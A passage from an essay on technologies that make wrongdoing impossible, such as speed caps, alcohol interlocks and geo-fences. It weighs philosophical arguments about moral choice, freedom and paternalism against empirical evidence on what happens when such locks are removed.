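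Perfect detection has the obvious attraction of leaving people the option to do wrong, but Brownsword worries that the option would then do moral community little good. He explains why with a story from Plato's *Republic*, in which a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, thinks anyone would do much the same, because people are just only for fear of the consequences. Brownsword draws the more hopeful lesson that moral reasons matter most when nobody can catch the wearer of the ring, because nothing else is left to restrain him. Under perfect detection, the fear of certain punishment would dominate everyone's thinking, and most people would do the right thing out of fear rather than for moral reasons.

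One reply is that this changes little, since many people already obey the law out of fear. Brownsword's East coasters answer that moral reasons can still influence a decision when the risk of punishment is modest, but not when it is overwhelming. But even an overwhelming risk need not change the reasons of a driver who would keep to 50 anyway. The threat of a fine plays no part in her decision, just as the device in the brain of the woman with the wallet played no part in hers. The threat matters more for people who have not yet formed their own view about speeding. Whether constant surveillance would stop them from forming one is an empirical question about how people develop, and Brownsword offers no evidence on it.

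He has two further objections to detection alone. It gives Alex the same choice, to obey or be punished, whether he is planning a prank, a gang rape or a murder, and so leaves everyone else exposed to the worst crimes. It also takes no account of past offences. Someone who has broken the law many times will be given the same choice again, even if a device could have stopped him from hurting anyone else.

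### Blocking only the gravest harms

Brownsword's second proposal puts safety first. Regulators may make an act impossible only if it seriously threatens people's basic interests. If the community considers the act indisputably wrong, the block may even be biological and permanent. Surveillance of lesser offences must not be too intrusive, and offenders receive treatment only with their informed consent. Alex could no longer kill or maim anyone, but he could still lead a life of petty mischief or choose to give it up.

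This proposal forbids much the same acts as the God Machine, but a community could enforce it with locks and barriers that leave people's thoughts alone. Brownsword expects critics to object that the line between serious and lesser harms is unclear, and to doubt that a convicted offender's consent would be properly informed. His main objection is that the proposal removes moral choice where the reasons for acting well are clearest. People cannot pursue any plans unless others refrain from attacking them. Someone who understands this understands why people owe one another respect, and a society that makes attacks impossible removes the best illustration of that reason.

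If grave crimes were the best setting for moral education, regulators should block petty offences and leave murder possible. Brownsword briefly considers using technology to deal with the kind of nuisance that British courts then tackled with anti-social behaviour orders, while serious crime stayed possible, so that people could choose to resist it. He doubts that anyone would think this a sensible first step, and that reaction counts against the main objection. Most people are also never tempted to kill, so blocking murder would take few actual decisions away from them, whereas a device that blocked every small lie or broken promise would interrupt them daily.

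In a variation on the proposal, regulators would protect the victim and leave the attacker alone. Brownsword imagines a light flak jacket that nobody can take off, so that when Alex hits someone, he feels as if he has punched a wall. The jacket would work like an airbag, and Alex could still choose whether to attack people. Brownsword suspects that this would not satisfy the chaplain's followers, because an attack that cannot hurt anybody is hardly a wrong, and people may not learn to do right unless they can do real wrong.

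He may give up on the jacket too quickly. In discussing the God Machine, Young remarks that an intended victim who learned of the attempt would see the would-be killer differently from then on. Likewise, with the jacket, Alex's victim would know that Alex had meant to hurt him, and could be angry, demand an apology or refuse to have anything more to do with him. Much of moral life consists of such responses, which depend more on the attempt than on any injury.

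### A means to safety or an end in itself

Neither compromise satisfies Brownsword, who traces the difficulty to uncertainty about why moral community matters. If it matters because it keeps people safe, regulators should replace it as soon as a technology keeps them safer. If it matters in itself, its defenders need a reason to offer people who do not already agree. He tries the critic Terry Eagleton's remark that being human, like playing snooker, is something one has to get good at, but fears that this would persuade only people who already value moral community.

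Brownsword's East coasters defend moral choice in the name of dignity, which could make them look like cultural conservatives. They make that same charge against people who would ban surrogacy or prostitution merely by calling them undignified. Brownsword replies that moral communities can reasonably disagree about surrogacy, but a community whose members had no moral choices to make could not be a moral community.

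For a stronger justification, Brownsword turns to the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a basic level of well-being, and cannot consistently claim these for herself while denying them to others. If he is right, reason requires morality of everyone who acts, whatever their local customs. Brownsword acknowledges that the argument is contested. Even if it succeeds, he would still have to show why it is not enough that West coasters already treat one another with respect in everything they outwardly do.

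Brownsword tries to close the gap by distinguishing act morality, which is satisfied when people do what is in fact required, from agent morality, which asks each person to judge sincerely what is required and act on it. Regulators who knew every moral truth could perhaps build act morality into the world. But regulators, like everyone else, have only their sincere judgements, so he concludes that they should be extremely cautious about blocking an act that somebody in good faith believes she ought to do.

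This argument is better than the chaplain's because it does not require victims to suffer for the sake of other people's characters. If a segregated bus company had fitted seats that unlocked only for passengers of the permitted race, no one could have protested by sitting in the wrong seat, and the company's mistake would have been harder to expose. The argument is much weaker against a device that prevents murder, since hardly anyone sincerely believes they ought to commit murder. It therefore fits the second proposal quite well, provided regulators block only acts that are wrong beyond serious dispute.

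Brownsword stopped short of that conclusion in 2006 and ended by wondering which coast a grown-up Alex would choose. By 2019 he was giving regulators a clearer order of priorities. The first was to protect what he calls the commons, the essential conditions for human social existence. Safety from people like Alex must be among those conditions, but in his earlier articles he left open whether the chance to choose differently from Alex is also one of them.

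## What users lose when the system has the last word

People can object to a lock simply because it takes away some of their freedom, even if they don't care about moral community. In his essay on behaviour-steering technology, Brey uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom to separate two ways a device can do this. A person has negative freedom to the extent that other people do not obstruct her actions, and positive freedom to the extent that she is her own master and acts on purposes she has thought out for herself.

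Brey imagines a king whom nobody dares to disobey but who makes every decision to please his father. The king has plenty of negative freedom but hardly any positive freedom, the reverse of Nelson Mandela in his prison cell.

A speed cap reduces negative freedom because it obstructs a driver who has already decided to hurry. Brey's more sinister examples are a car that cannot be driven into districts the city government has closed, and a car in a fundamentalist country that starts only if its camera detects a male driver. These cars also obstruct drivers who already know where they want to go.

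A device reduces positive freedom when it takes over the user's goals. Brey doesn't object to a vacuum cleaner that adjusts its own suction, since the user has already decided to clean the carpet, but he objects to a car that decides where its owner wants to go, or how fast, and to a word processor that changes a writer's style without letting her overrule it. He thinks a few restrictions on movement leave positive freedom, which he calls "autonomy" in this essay, intact. Devices endanger it when they condition essential parts of people's lives and begin to shape their plans.

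What drivers lose to a speed cap depends on why they want to go fast. The cap only obstructs a commuter who wants to get to work, but someone who drives for the thrill loses the point of driving.

Handing decisions to machines can also increase a person's control. In his article on ambient intelligence, Brey reports an argument by David Tennenhouse, then a vice-president at Intel Research, that people surrounded by hundreds of computers cannot instruct them all and will have more time for important matters if the computers act without waiting for instructions. Users would gain some freedom and lose some, and it is not obvious how to weigh the gain against the loss.

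### A world without private law

Lucy offers a thought experiment about private law, which covers contracts, property and compensation for injuries. He imagines replacing most of it with technology overnight. Contracts become programs that run automatically. Geo-fences, boundaries enforced by location technology, keep people off one another's land. Infallible self-driving cars and robot surgeons end negligence, and an incorruptible digital register settles who owns what.

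His "intuitive response" is that people would have less agency in this world. Nobody would decide whether to keep a contract or drive carefully, and people would no longer discuss what counts as doing a job properly. A patient could ask her robot surgeon about other treatments, but the robot would probably not raise the subject unless somebody had programmed it to. A landowner who thought the register was wrong could not contest it unless the designers had provided a way to do so.

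Lucy considers three objections. One is that people freed from contracts and lawsuits would find better things to do, and so would exercise their agency elsewhere. He quotes Marx and Engels's picture of a person who can hunt in the morning and criticise after dinner. Lucy admits that a guarantee of this outcome would prove the intuitive response wrong, but he thinks it unlikely, because the companies developing the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. That record is a good reason to distrust the companies, but a weaker reason to think that people would waste the time they saved, since people can usually find their own uses for free time.

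Another objection is that agency would move from people to machines, leaving the total unchanged. Lucy accepts that machines can have agency in a thin sense, which Hildebrandt attributes even to a program that turns on the heating when the temperature falls. But Lucy argues that it matters who has the agency. People, and quite possibly many animals, have a value that does not depend on their usefulness, which philosophers following Kant trace to the capacity to set goals for oneself. Tools are valuable only for what they do for others. This reply is convincing, but it concedes that the total amount of agency is not what matters most.

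The remaining objection is that nobody can count agency, so it makes no sense to speak of more or less of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it bizarre to treat liberty as a measurable commodity, and the philosopher Charles Taylor called a quantitative conception of freedom "a non-starter". Lucy replies with a method for measuring freedom that Hillel Steiner proposed and Ian Carter developed. Every action is an exercise of agency, so counting the actions open to a person also counts her opportunities for agency.

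### Counting free acts

Steiner divides the number of acts a person is free to perform by the number she is either free or unfree to perform:

freedom = F / (F + U)

F is the number of free acts and U the number of unfree ones. An act is unfree if other people prevent it, including through things they have built. Natural obstacles do not count, so a person who cannot jump over a house is neither free nor unfree to do so.

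Anyone using the formula has to decide what counts as one act. In one of Steiner's examples, a man tenses his finger, pulls a trigger, kills someone and saves four lives. Carter treats these as one act under several descriptions, because the man did everything else by tensing his finger and could have foreseen the results. Carter also counts kinds of act, such as buying a book, instead of every possible purchase. And he counts only acts that can occur together. Two people crushed in a crowd may be unable to raise their arms at the same time, though both can shout for help.

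Lucy applies the method to a geo-fence. One person can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from Z's premises and drink it, and walk away. A second person can walk down the street and walk away, but a geo-fence stops him from getting the juice. By Steiner's formula, the first person scores 3/3 and the second 2/3. Lucy concludes that the first has more freedom and more agency.

This comparison leaves out Z, who cannot drink her juice if someone else has drunk it. The geo-fence that takes away an act from the second person may therefore preserve one for Z. Carter's method can cover whole groups, and a fair assessment of a geo-fence would need to include the people it protects.

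The formula gives a more surprising result when a device also makes new acts possible. Suppose a cyclist has eight rides open to her, and landowners have closed two others. She buys an electric bicycle that brakes itself above 25 km/h. She can no longer do her fast downhill run, but the motor takes her to five hilltop villages she never had the strength to reach. Because the hills were a natural obstacle, those five rides were previously neither free nor unfree. They now count as free.

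| | Old bicycle | Electric bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Free acts | 8 | 12 |
| Unfree acts | 2 | 3 |
| Free acts divided by all acts | 8/10 = 0.8 | 12/15 = 0.8 |
| Free acts minus unfree acts | 6 | 9 |

By Steiner's ratio she is as free as before, although she has four more rides to choose from. Lucy also describes the measure as subtracting the unavailable acts from the available ones, which raises her freedom from 6 to 9. He adds that someone interested only in agency could count just the available acts, which would give 8 and 12. The bicycle with the built-in restriction therefore scores higher on two of the three calculations.

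Lucy avoids this difficulty by assuming that everything outside private law stays the same. On that assumption the intuitive response is probably right, but the technologies he describes would almost certainly change other parts of life too. A self-driving car that makes careless driving impossible, for example, also lets a blind person travel alone.

### Acts of unequal worth

None of these calculations accounts for what the acts are worth. If the downhill run was the cyclist's greatest pleasure, five villages may not make up for losing it. A government that barred people from polling stations but introduced twenty new kinds of entertainment could still raise everyone's score.

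Carter defends this way of counting by arguing that freedom is valuable partly for its own sake, beyond the particular things it lets people do. That is a reason to count every blocked act as a loss, but not to count all losses as equal. Lucy faces a similar problem, since most of the acts that disappear from his imagined world are what he calls "bad stuff", such as breaking contracts and driving carelessly. He suggests that agency may be valuable even when people use it badly, but says relatively little to defend this.

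Carter's count also excludes decisions not to act. A driver who holds back from overtaking outside a school is exercising agency, as Lucy agrees, but an observer could not locate and count her restraint as an event. Yet Brownsword wants to preserve this kind of restraint above all.

A device can also take over a user's goals without blocking anything. If a music player always chooses the next song, its owner can still play any other, so the count of her options stays the same even if she has stopped choosing music altogether. The count can show that a device has removed options, and roughly how many, but not whether the user is better off. It also misses the loss of positive freedom that worried Brey.

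### Technology paternalism

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) asked whether the user or the machine can overrule the other. Paternalism means restricting or correcting people for their own good. In technology paternalism, a machine does this to its user autonomously.

In *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, Nova (2008) quotes the two conditions that Spiekermann and Pallas add to the ordinary notion of paternalism. The machine acts autonomously, and its coded rules can make it an "absolute" force that nobody can overrule. A human father, by contrast, may relent if his child gives him a good reason.

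One of their examples is a car that beeps when the driver hasn't fastened her seat belt. The beeping meets the second condition poorly, since she can put up with the noise. The American interlock fits better, at least for drivers who did not know how to disconnect it. Others have since used the term more loosely. BigBrotherAwards' *Technology Paternalism* (2024), a speech for a German prize that calls out threats to privacy, criticizes a door alarm on high-speed trains that startles even passengers who are staying on board. Passengers cannot turn the alarm off, but it doesn't stop them from doing anything.

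Spiekermann and Pallas do not blame the machines, which only follow rules people have given them. They identify engineers, marketers and regulators as the possible real patrons. As a remedy they propose a "right for the last word", under which people could generally overrule a machine's decisions, with exceptions only after very careful thought.

The main exception is for actions that harm others, which Spiekermann and Pallas would let a machine restrict. They think someone who drills without safety glasses, however, should be free to take the risk and bear the consequences. By this test, the seat-belt interlock was paternalistic because it mostly protected the people wearing the belts. A speed cap is much easier to defend because a speeding driver also endangers pedestrians.

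Users' right to the last word conflicts with Weiser's hope that people would stop noticing computers, because a person can't overrule a machine's decision without knowing the machine has made one. Spiekermann and Pallas ask whether designers can ever reconcile control, which requires attention, with systems that are supposed to need none.

People seem to care about control. Spiekermann, in *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, presented about 4,000 people with scenarios that included a smart refrigerator and speed assistance. Their sense of control strongly influenced how they felt about a system, and so whether they would use or buy it, while privacy worries mattered less than some researchers had expected. Rochi (2024), in *Essays on Technology Paternalism*, developed a questionnaire that measures how paternalistic people find products such as robot vacuum cleaners. But both studies measure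 perceptions, and people can feel in control of a device that serves someone else's interests without their knowledge.

### Potholes, gritting lorries and a satellite button

In *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) compared the idea of technology paternalism with what they saw during two years at a British road-maintenance company. They interviewed managers and crews, rode in the vans and watched people work.

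The company was paternalistic before it had any smart devices. Managers could discipline a worker for not wearing a high-visibility jacket, and workers complained of "nanny culture", but they also used the safety rules for their own purposes. One two-man crew, told to mend potholes, explained that they could not safely fill those in the middle of the road without two more people to divert the traffic. The depot wanted them to get on with the job, and they eventually filled the holes anyway, one working while the other looked out for cars.

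Both sides could appeal to safety in a dispute over a planned button that would record the position of road defects by satellite. Inspectors would have to stand beside each defect and press the button on a handheld computer. One inspector objected that on a busy roundabout he preferred to memorise the defect from his car and write it down once he had parked. Managers replied that exact positions would spare repair crews from spending time on the road looking for the right pothole. But the system was accurate only to within ten metres, so a crew might still not know which pothole to fill.

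The company had already fitted satellite tracking to its gritting lorries, which treat icy roads, to trace stolen vehicles and prove to clients what work it had done. A manager assured the drivers that nobody would watch the data all day, but the company later used the data to discipline some of them for speeding. The drivers challenged the figures because they had seen the system put lorries in the wrong place during tests. They accepted them only after the manager explained how the system calculated speed. After the records showed that a driver in an accident had never exceeded the limit, many of the drivers came to like the system better.

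Kinder and colleagues conclude that managers introduced the devices because the workplace was already paternalistic, and that the devices controlled people much less than managers had intended. The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second rests partly on a forecast, because the inspectors did not yet have their button. The tracking system also only collected information, and managers decided what to do with it. Drivers could therefore argue with a person, which Spiekermann and Pallas feared people would be unable to do.

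The fieldwork raises a better objection to their test of harm to others. An employee who injures himself by drilling without glasses may sue his employer, who then pays for a risk the employee chose to take. Kinder and colleagues point out that employers may have to choose between being paternalistic and being sued.

### Guessing what the user wants

The road workers could tell their managers what they wanted. Designers of ambient intelligence hoped that devices would infer what people wanted from their behaviour, so that people would not need to say it. Weiser imagined a bedroom that would detect restless rolling in the morning as a sign that its occupant would soon want coffee.

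In an essay in *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing* (edited by Phillips and Wiegerling, 2007), Søraker and Brey argue that this hope relies on behaviourism, the largely discredited theory that behaviour alone can explain what people do. A man who reaches for a cup of coffee may want to drink it, but he may also want the cup or fear that a child will spill it. He may even think it is tea. An observer can tell what he wants from his movement only by already knowing a good deal about his beliefs and fears.

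As a result, users adapt to the device just as it adapts to them. Søraker and Brey compare this to training a pet, which requires clear and predictable signals. They assumed that such devices would be no cleverer than most pets, which is no longer true of the best systems. But even a cleverer device has to interpret ambiguous behaviour, which people themselves often misread. Gestures also mean different things in different cultures, so a device designed in one country may work badly for users from another.

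Devices that learn a person's habits tend to work best when only that person uses them. A television that has adapted to one viewer may lose accuracy when the rest of the family joins in, which gives her a reason to watch alone. These devices also handle unusual events badly. Nova imagines a system that calls the emergency services because a grandmother has not opened her refrigerator for two weeks, when she is just visiting her grandson.

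Brey thinks better guesses would create a different problem. Suppose a device concludes, by a process too complex for it to explain, that its owner wants to order two hundred bottles of Chardonnay. If she disagrees, she has to distrust either the device or herself. The device may also serve someone else's interests. The consultancy Accenture described a Barbie doll that would detect which clothes it already had and order more from the manufacturer with the child's pocket money.

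An override would let the owner cancel the wine, but it would help little unless it were easy to use. Søraker and Brey doubt that an override is enough, because these systems are meant to spare people from giving instructions, and constant corrections would defeat that purpose. Many people never learn to configure a video recorder or a phone, so they may go along with whatever the device requires. Where several people share a device, such as an office heating system, those who understand the settings would have more influence over it than everyone else.

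### The off switch in European cars

The European rules on speed assistance largely meet this standard. The car has to estimate the speed limit, but it doesn't have to guess what the driver wants. While the rules were being prepared, the European Commission described the driver as "always in full control" of the car's speed.

Under the technical rules, as amended in 2023, drivers must be able to switch off just the system's warnings or speed control without switching off the whole system, according to the European Commission. A light stays on while the whole system is off, and switching the system back on must not take more actions than switching it off. If the car has no reliable reading and displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark beside the number. The driver can then see that the number is uncertain, which she needs to know to overrule the system sensibly.

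Since the system comes back on at every start, the driver can switch it off for a journey but not permanently. The road-safety group ETSC wanted switching off to require a sequence of actions, so that drivers would not confuse it with briefly overriding the system by pressing the pedal. It also cited a carmakers' survey suggesting that drivers would be 90 per cent likely to switch off a system that beeped. If so, letting drivers switch the system off may sacrifice some of the safety it was meant to provide.

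Regulators wanted to know how often drivers use this right, so manufacturers must report what share of driving happens with the system on, and how much of it with the driver overriding the speed limit the system perceives. The authorities had to pass the combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for two years afterward. Unlike Virginia's speed limiter, the European system may not keep a continuous record of a driver's speeding beyond what it needs to function or what other vehicle rules require.

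The override may not last. In July 2026, The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) reported that the Commission was examining technology to slow speeding cars automatically. The law had not changed, despite the headline. Petrík wrote more cautiously in *Pípanie bola len predohra* (2026) that the Commission was reportedly considering a new generation of speed assistance that could reduce engine power. Some existing systems already do that, so the important question is whether drivers could still exceed the limit by pressing the pedal harder.

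ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states in September to reject two speed-related functions of Tesla's driver-assistance system. A speed offset lets a driver choose in advance how far above the posted limit the car should travel. The driver then decides to speed only once and leaves the speeding to the car, rather than having to keep making that decision while pressing the pedal.

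## Whether blocking wrongdoing weakens people's sense of duty

Brownsword's argument about moral community concerns what people can choose while a lock is in place. A separate question is whether living with the lock changes their sense of duty. A driver whose car has held her to 50 km/h for years may still think she ought to keep to 50, or she may have stopped thinking about it. Her sense of obligation is easier to observe when somebody removes the cap or she borrows a car without one.

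### Kerr on automated virtue

The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr thought that digital locks would make people morally worse. Kerr (2010) wrote *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* in response to a Canadian bill that would have prohibited people from breaking the locks on copyrighted works. He asked what would happen if governments and companies used such locks everywhere to control all kinds of conduct.

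Karen Levy describes the chapter in Jotwell's *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, a collection of short reviews published in his memory. Kerr recalled go-karts at Disneyland that no child could crash, and a supermarket trolley that locked at the edge of the shop's land. He had parked several hundred metres past that edge, so he had to carry what he could to his car. Kerr wrote that such locks leave "no room for forgiveness". This one was presumably meant to stop thieves, but it also stopped a customer who had paid.

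Kerr's argument follows Aristotle, who thought that people become good by doing good things, much as they learn the lyre by playing it. To act well, they need practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for, which they develop by making choices and sometimes getting them wrong. Kerr argued that preventing wrongdoing does not make people virtuous, and concluded that widespread digital locks would weaken people's ability and desire to develop practical wisdom.

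Brownsword could be right about the value of moral choice regardless of how blocking wrongdoing affects people's character, but Kerr's claim is partly a prediction that evidence could count against. Kerr was worried about locks in every part of life, so one speed cap might do little harm. He was also worried about how people acquire virtue, which suggests that a capped car would be more likely to harm the character of a teenager learning to drive than that of someone who had been driving for thirty years.

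### What should happen when the lock comes off

If a sense of duty weakens without practice, people should behave worse after a block is removed than similar people who never had one. A driver whose speed limiter was removed, for example, would speed more than a neighbour who never had one, because she had lost the habit of restraining herself.

Economists expect harm for a different reason, which they call crowding out. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, describe the risk that people who face a minimum requirement will stop making a voluntary effort and do only what is required. A considerate driver might take the cap as a sign of distrust and become less considerate in ways that it doesn't control. This harm should appear while the cap is still in place, and it will continue after the cap is removed if her goodwill doesn't return.

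Enforced compliance could also become a habit. After a year capped at 50, that speed might feel normal, and the driver would keep to it after the cap was removed. Aristotle's claim that lawmakers make citizens good by training them in good habits supports this prediction as well as Kerr's. The driver would then speed less than her neighbour, though perhaps without thinking about why.

Alternatively, a lock may work only while it is there and change nothing else. To distinguish these predictions, researchers need to compare people who had the lock with similar people who did not. Comparing the driver with her earlier self would be misleading if something else, such as having a child or being arrested, had changed her in the meantime.

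### Breath tests that lock the ignition

The alcohol interlock, which keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, has produced the largest body of evidence on what happens after a block is removed. *Alcohol interlock* (Nieuwkamp, Martensen and Meesmann, 2017) reports that most programmes require another breath sample every 20 to 30 minutes during the journey, partly so that a sober friend cannot start the car for someone who has been drinking. The device also detects hotwiring and logs test results and engine use. According to *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, it gives the driver time to stop somewhere safe and take the test before it turns off the engine.

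The medical-evidence organisation Cochrane searched for controlled trials up to 2002 in which some convicted drink-drivers joined an interlock programme and others received the usual licence suspension or treatment. It found eleven, but only one had assigned offenders to the two groups at random. Random assignment matters because drivers who volunteer for an interlock may already be keener to reform.

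Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* reports that, in the randomised trial, the relative risk of reoffending was 0.36 while the device was in the car (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63). For every 100 drivers who reoffended after the usual punishment, about 36 did so in an equally large group with interlocks, though any number from 21 to 63 would be reasonably compatible with the data. Neither this trial nor the other ten provided evidence that the benefit continued after the device was removed.

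Later reviews reached the same conclusion. Elder and colleagues added four studies in *Effectiveness of ignition interlocks for preventing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes* (2011) and found that re-arrest rates returned to roughly those of the comparison groups after the devices were removed. Nieuwkamp and colleagues report from that review's combined figures that drivers with an interlock were 75 per cent less likely to reoffend than the comparison group. After removal, over follow-up periods averaging 31 months, they were 7 per cent less likely, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

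Interlocks do not prevent all reoffending, because offenders can still drive a car that doesn't have one. Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, cites a sample of drivers with interlocks in New Mexico. Of those arrested again for drink-driving, 76 per cent were in a car without the device.

Voas and other colleagues later interviewed 153 convicted drivers in upstate New York about their drinking and driving, starting with the weeks before their arrest. Newswise reports that the drivers had driven while over the legal alcohol limit about three times a month. Driving after drinking fell by 82 per cent between arrest and installation of the interlock, and by a further 58 per cent while the interlock was in place. If the rate before arrest was 100, it fell to 18, then to about 8, and returned to about 18 after the interlock was removed.

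The interlock's apparent effect depends heavily on which figures are compared. Most of the lasting improvement came before anybody installed a device, probably because of the arrest and its consequences. Comparing the first figure with the last might therefore make the interlock seem to have caused a lasting reform, while comparing only the last two could suggest that it had made the drivers worse. The sample was small, and the figures depend on what drivers were willing to admit.

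### The Swedish exception

Sweden combined the interlock with an effort to address the drinking itself. According to *How effective is an alcohol interlock in preventing risky road user behaviour?*, from the Dutch road-safety research institute SWOV, Swedish results suggest that behaviour can change more permanently if a programme tackles the cause of the alcohol problem and continues medical check-ups after the interlock is removed.

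The size of the Swedish effect is uncertain. Nieuwkamp and colleagues write that none of the drivers with interlocks reoffended during the follow-up period, compared with 4.4 per cent of the control group. But their summary table seems to place this result in the period when drivers still had the device, and gives a reoffending rate of 1.8 per cent afterwards. They also note that the programme selected its drivers differently from other studies. Even if the improvement lasted, the treatment and check-ups may have caused it. The Swedish results therefore suggest that a block can accompany lasting change, but they do not show that the block causes it.

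### Neither lasting training nor lasting damage

The studies detected no difference in reoffending between drivers who had given back their alcohol interlocks and the comparison group. This counts against the prediction that months of enforced sobriety at the wheel create a lasting habit, which would have reduced reoffending, and also against the prediction that the interlock weakens drivers' sense of duty, which would have increased it.

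This evidence does not rule out small effects. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, since some drivers may have formed a better habit while others became more careless. The comparison groups had been punished too, often by losing their licences. Voas cites research in which up to 80 per cent of suspended drivers drove anyway, which suggests that many were still deciding every day whether to obey. The studies therefore compare a physical block with a rule backed by penalties, which is close to the comparison that interested Brownsword.

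Drivers do learn something while the interlock is in the car. Voas reports that they are locked out less often over time, although their total drinking does not fall. Nieuwkamp and colleagues describe research that tested drivers for biological signs of heavy drinking before installation and again eight months into the programme, and found no difference. Drivers apparently learn when the car will start and plan their drinking around it. That knowledge gives them no reason to stay sober once the device is removed.

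### Why drink-drivers are a poor test of duty

These results are weaker evidence about people's sense of duty than they first appear. Many of the offenders drank heavily, and a drinker decides whether to drive home when alcohol has already impaired her judgement. She may feel ashamed every morning and still drink and drive again that night. Her reoffending would then reflect her drinking and self-control more than her sense of duty to other people on the road.

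A driver can also stay out of trouble without any sense of duty. He may fear prison or drive on roads with few police. Official records count only offenders who get caught, so a change in his sense of duty might never appear in them.

Convicted drink-drivers are also unusual in having already broken the rule that the device enforces, often more than once. If their sense of duty was already weak, an interlock could do little to weaken it further. Kerr's prediction is more worrying for people who have always driven sober because they think they should, and courts do not order interlocks for them. Drivers who get interlocks are unusual even among offenders. Voas cites an analysis of 17 studies in which the median participation rate was only 13 per cent.

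### Speed assistance in ordinary cars

Trials of speed assistance involve more typical drivers, since many otherwise law-abiding people speed. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist*, an Australian study, cites international trials in which supportive systems reduced speeding by up to 53 per cent. It describes the effect of systems that only warn as less certain. It also cites research showing that people's attitudes strongly predict whether they intend to override speed assistance to speed.

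In field trials between 2004 and 2006, British researchers tested a system that limited a car's speed but let drivers override it. Lai and Carsten analysed the speeds in a 2012 article and found that drivers tended to override the system on the roads where they perhaps needed it most. Those who overrode it also tended to be the drivers whose safety it could have improved most. An override leaves the choice with the driver, as Brownsword and Kerr would want, but weakens the protection where other road users most need it.

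The same trials provide the most direct test of what happens after speed assistance is removed. Participants drove for 28 days without it, 112 days with it and another 28 days without it. In *Can Enforced Behaviour Change Attitudes* (2012), Chorlton and Conner compared the drivers' behaviour with their answers to questionnaires. Participants drove a smaller share of their distance above the limit with the system on, but this improvement disappeared when it was turned off. Their stated intention to speed, however, weakened and stayed weaker after the system was removed. They were also less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner.

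This evidence counts slightly against Kerr's prediction, because the drivers' attitudes improved after months of having their speed limited. It counts at least as much against the idea that compliance becomes a habit, because their driving went back to what it had been. The change in attitude also may not have been moral. A driver who discovers that speeding saves little time has learned something about her own interests, and may care no more about pedestrians than she did before.

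Four months is also short, and the participants were adults who could override the system and knew it was temporary. A fairer test of Kerr's prediction would follow new drivers who learned in capped cars and then moved to ordinary ones. Another would observe capped drivers in places their device doesn't cover. For example, Virginia's limiter doesn't enforce temporary limits at roadworks, so a driver there must notice the sign and slow down herself. If she had come to rely on the cap, she should miss more of those signs than other drivers. The American seat-belt interlock can't provide the missing evidence, because so many owners disconnected it.

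### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), an experiment on parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that ran for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to stay behind with the child. The contract mentioned no penalty.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who were more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, a notice on the board announced, without explanation, that the fine was cancelled. The other four centres never had a fine.

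| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when it ended. The small further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant. Lateness remained higher than in the comparison group, which is what people who worry that locks weaken the sense of duty would expect after a lock is removed.

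Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot decide between them from their data. One is that the fine changed what lateness meant to parents. Before the fine, parents saw the teacher who waited as generous and felt they should not exploit her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked, and they still treated her time as a commodity after the fine was removed.

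The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have excluded their child. The fine led them to think that the worst they faced was a charge of 10 shekels. Cancelling it gave them no reason to fear anything worse, so they went on being late. If this is what happened, the parents became less cautious, but their sense of obligation may not have changed.

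In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues did not find the same effect. They described a similar situation to people recruited online and asked how late they expected to be. Fines reduced the lateness people anticipated but did not shift the moral concerns that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. However, people who imagine collecting a child may not accurately predict what they would do on a busy afternoon.

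Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell by about 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. They give three reasons why the result differed from the one in Haifa: the town consulted parents and staff before introducing the fine, it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused employees, and it charged more for longer delays and higher incomes, with exclusion of the child as a last resort.

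The town had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. But the possibility of exclusion fits the explanation based on information, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think a small payment was the worst that could happen. The consultation fits the explanation based on meaning, because a fine that parents had helped to design would be harder to mistake for a price. Asnières did not withdraw its fine during the period studied, so it provides no evidence about whether good behaviour would have lasted without one.

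### Required to give at least ten

In Haifa, parents could still be late if they paid. An experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*, was more like a lock because it made some choices impossible. It paired strangers in a laboratory. One, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who had none. For each point the agent gave up, the principal received two.

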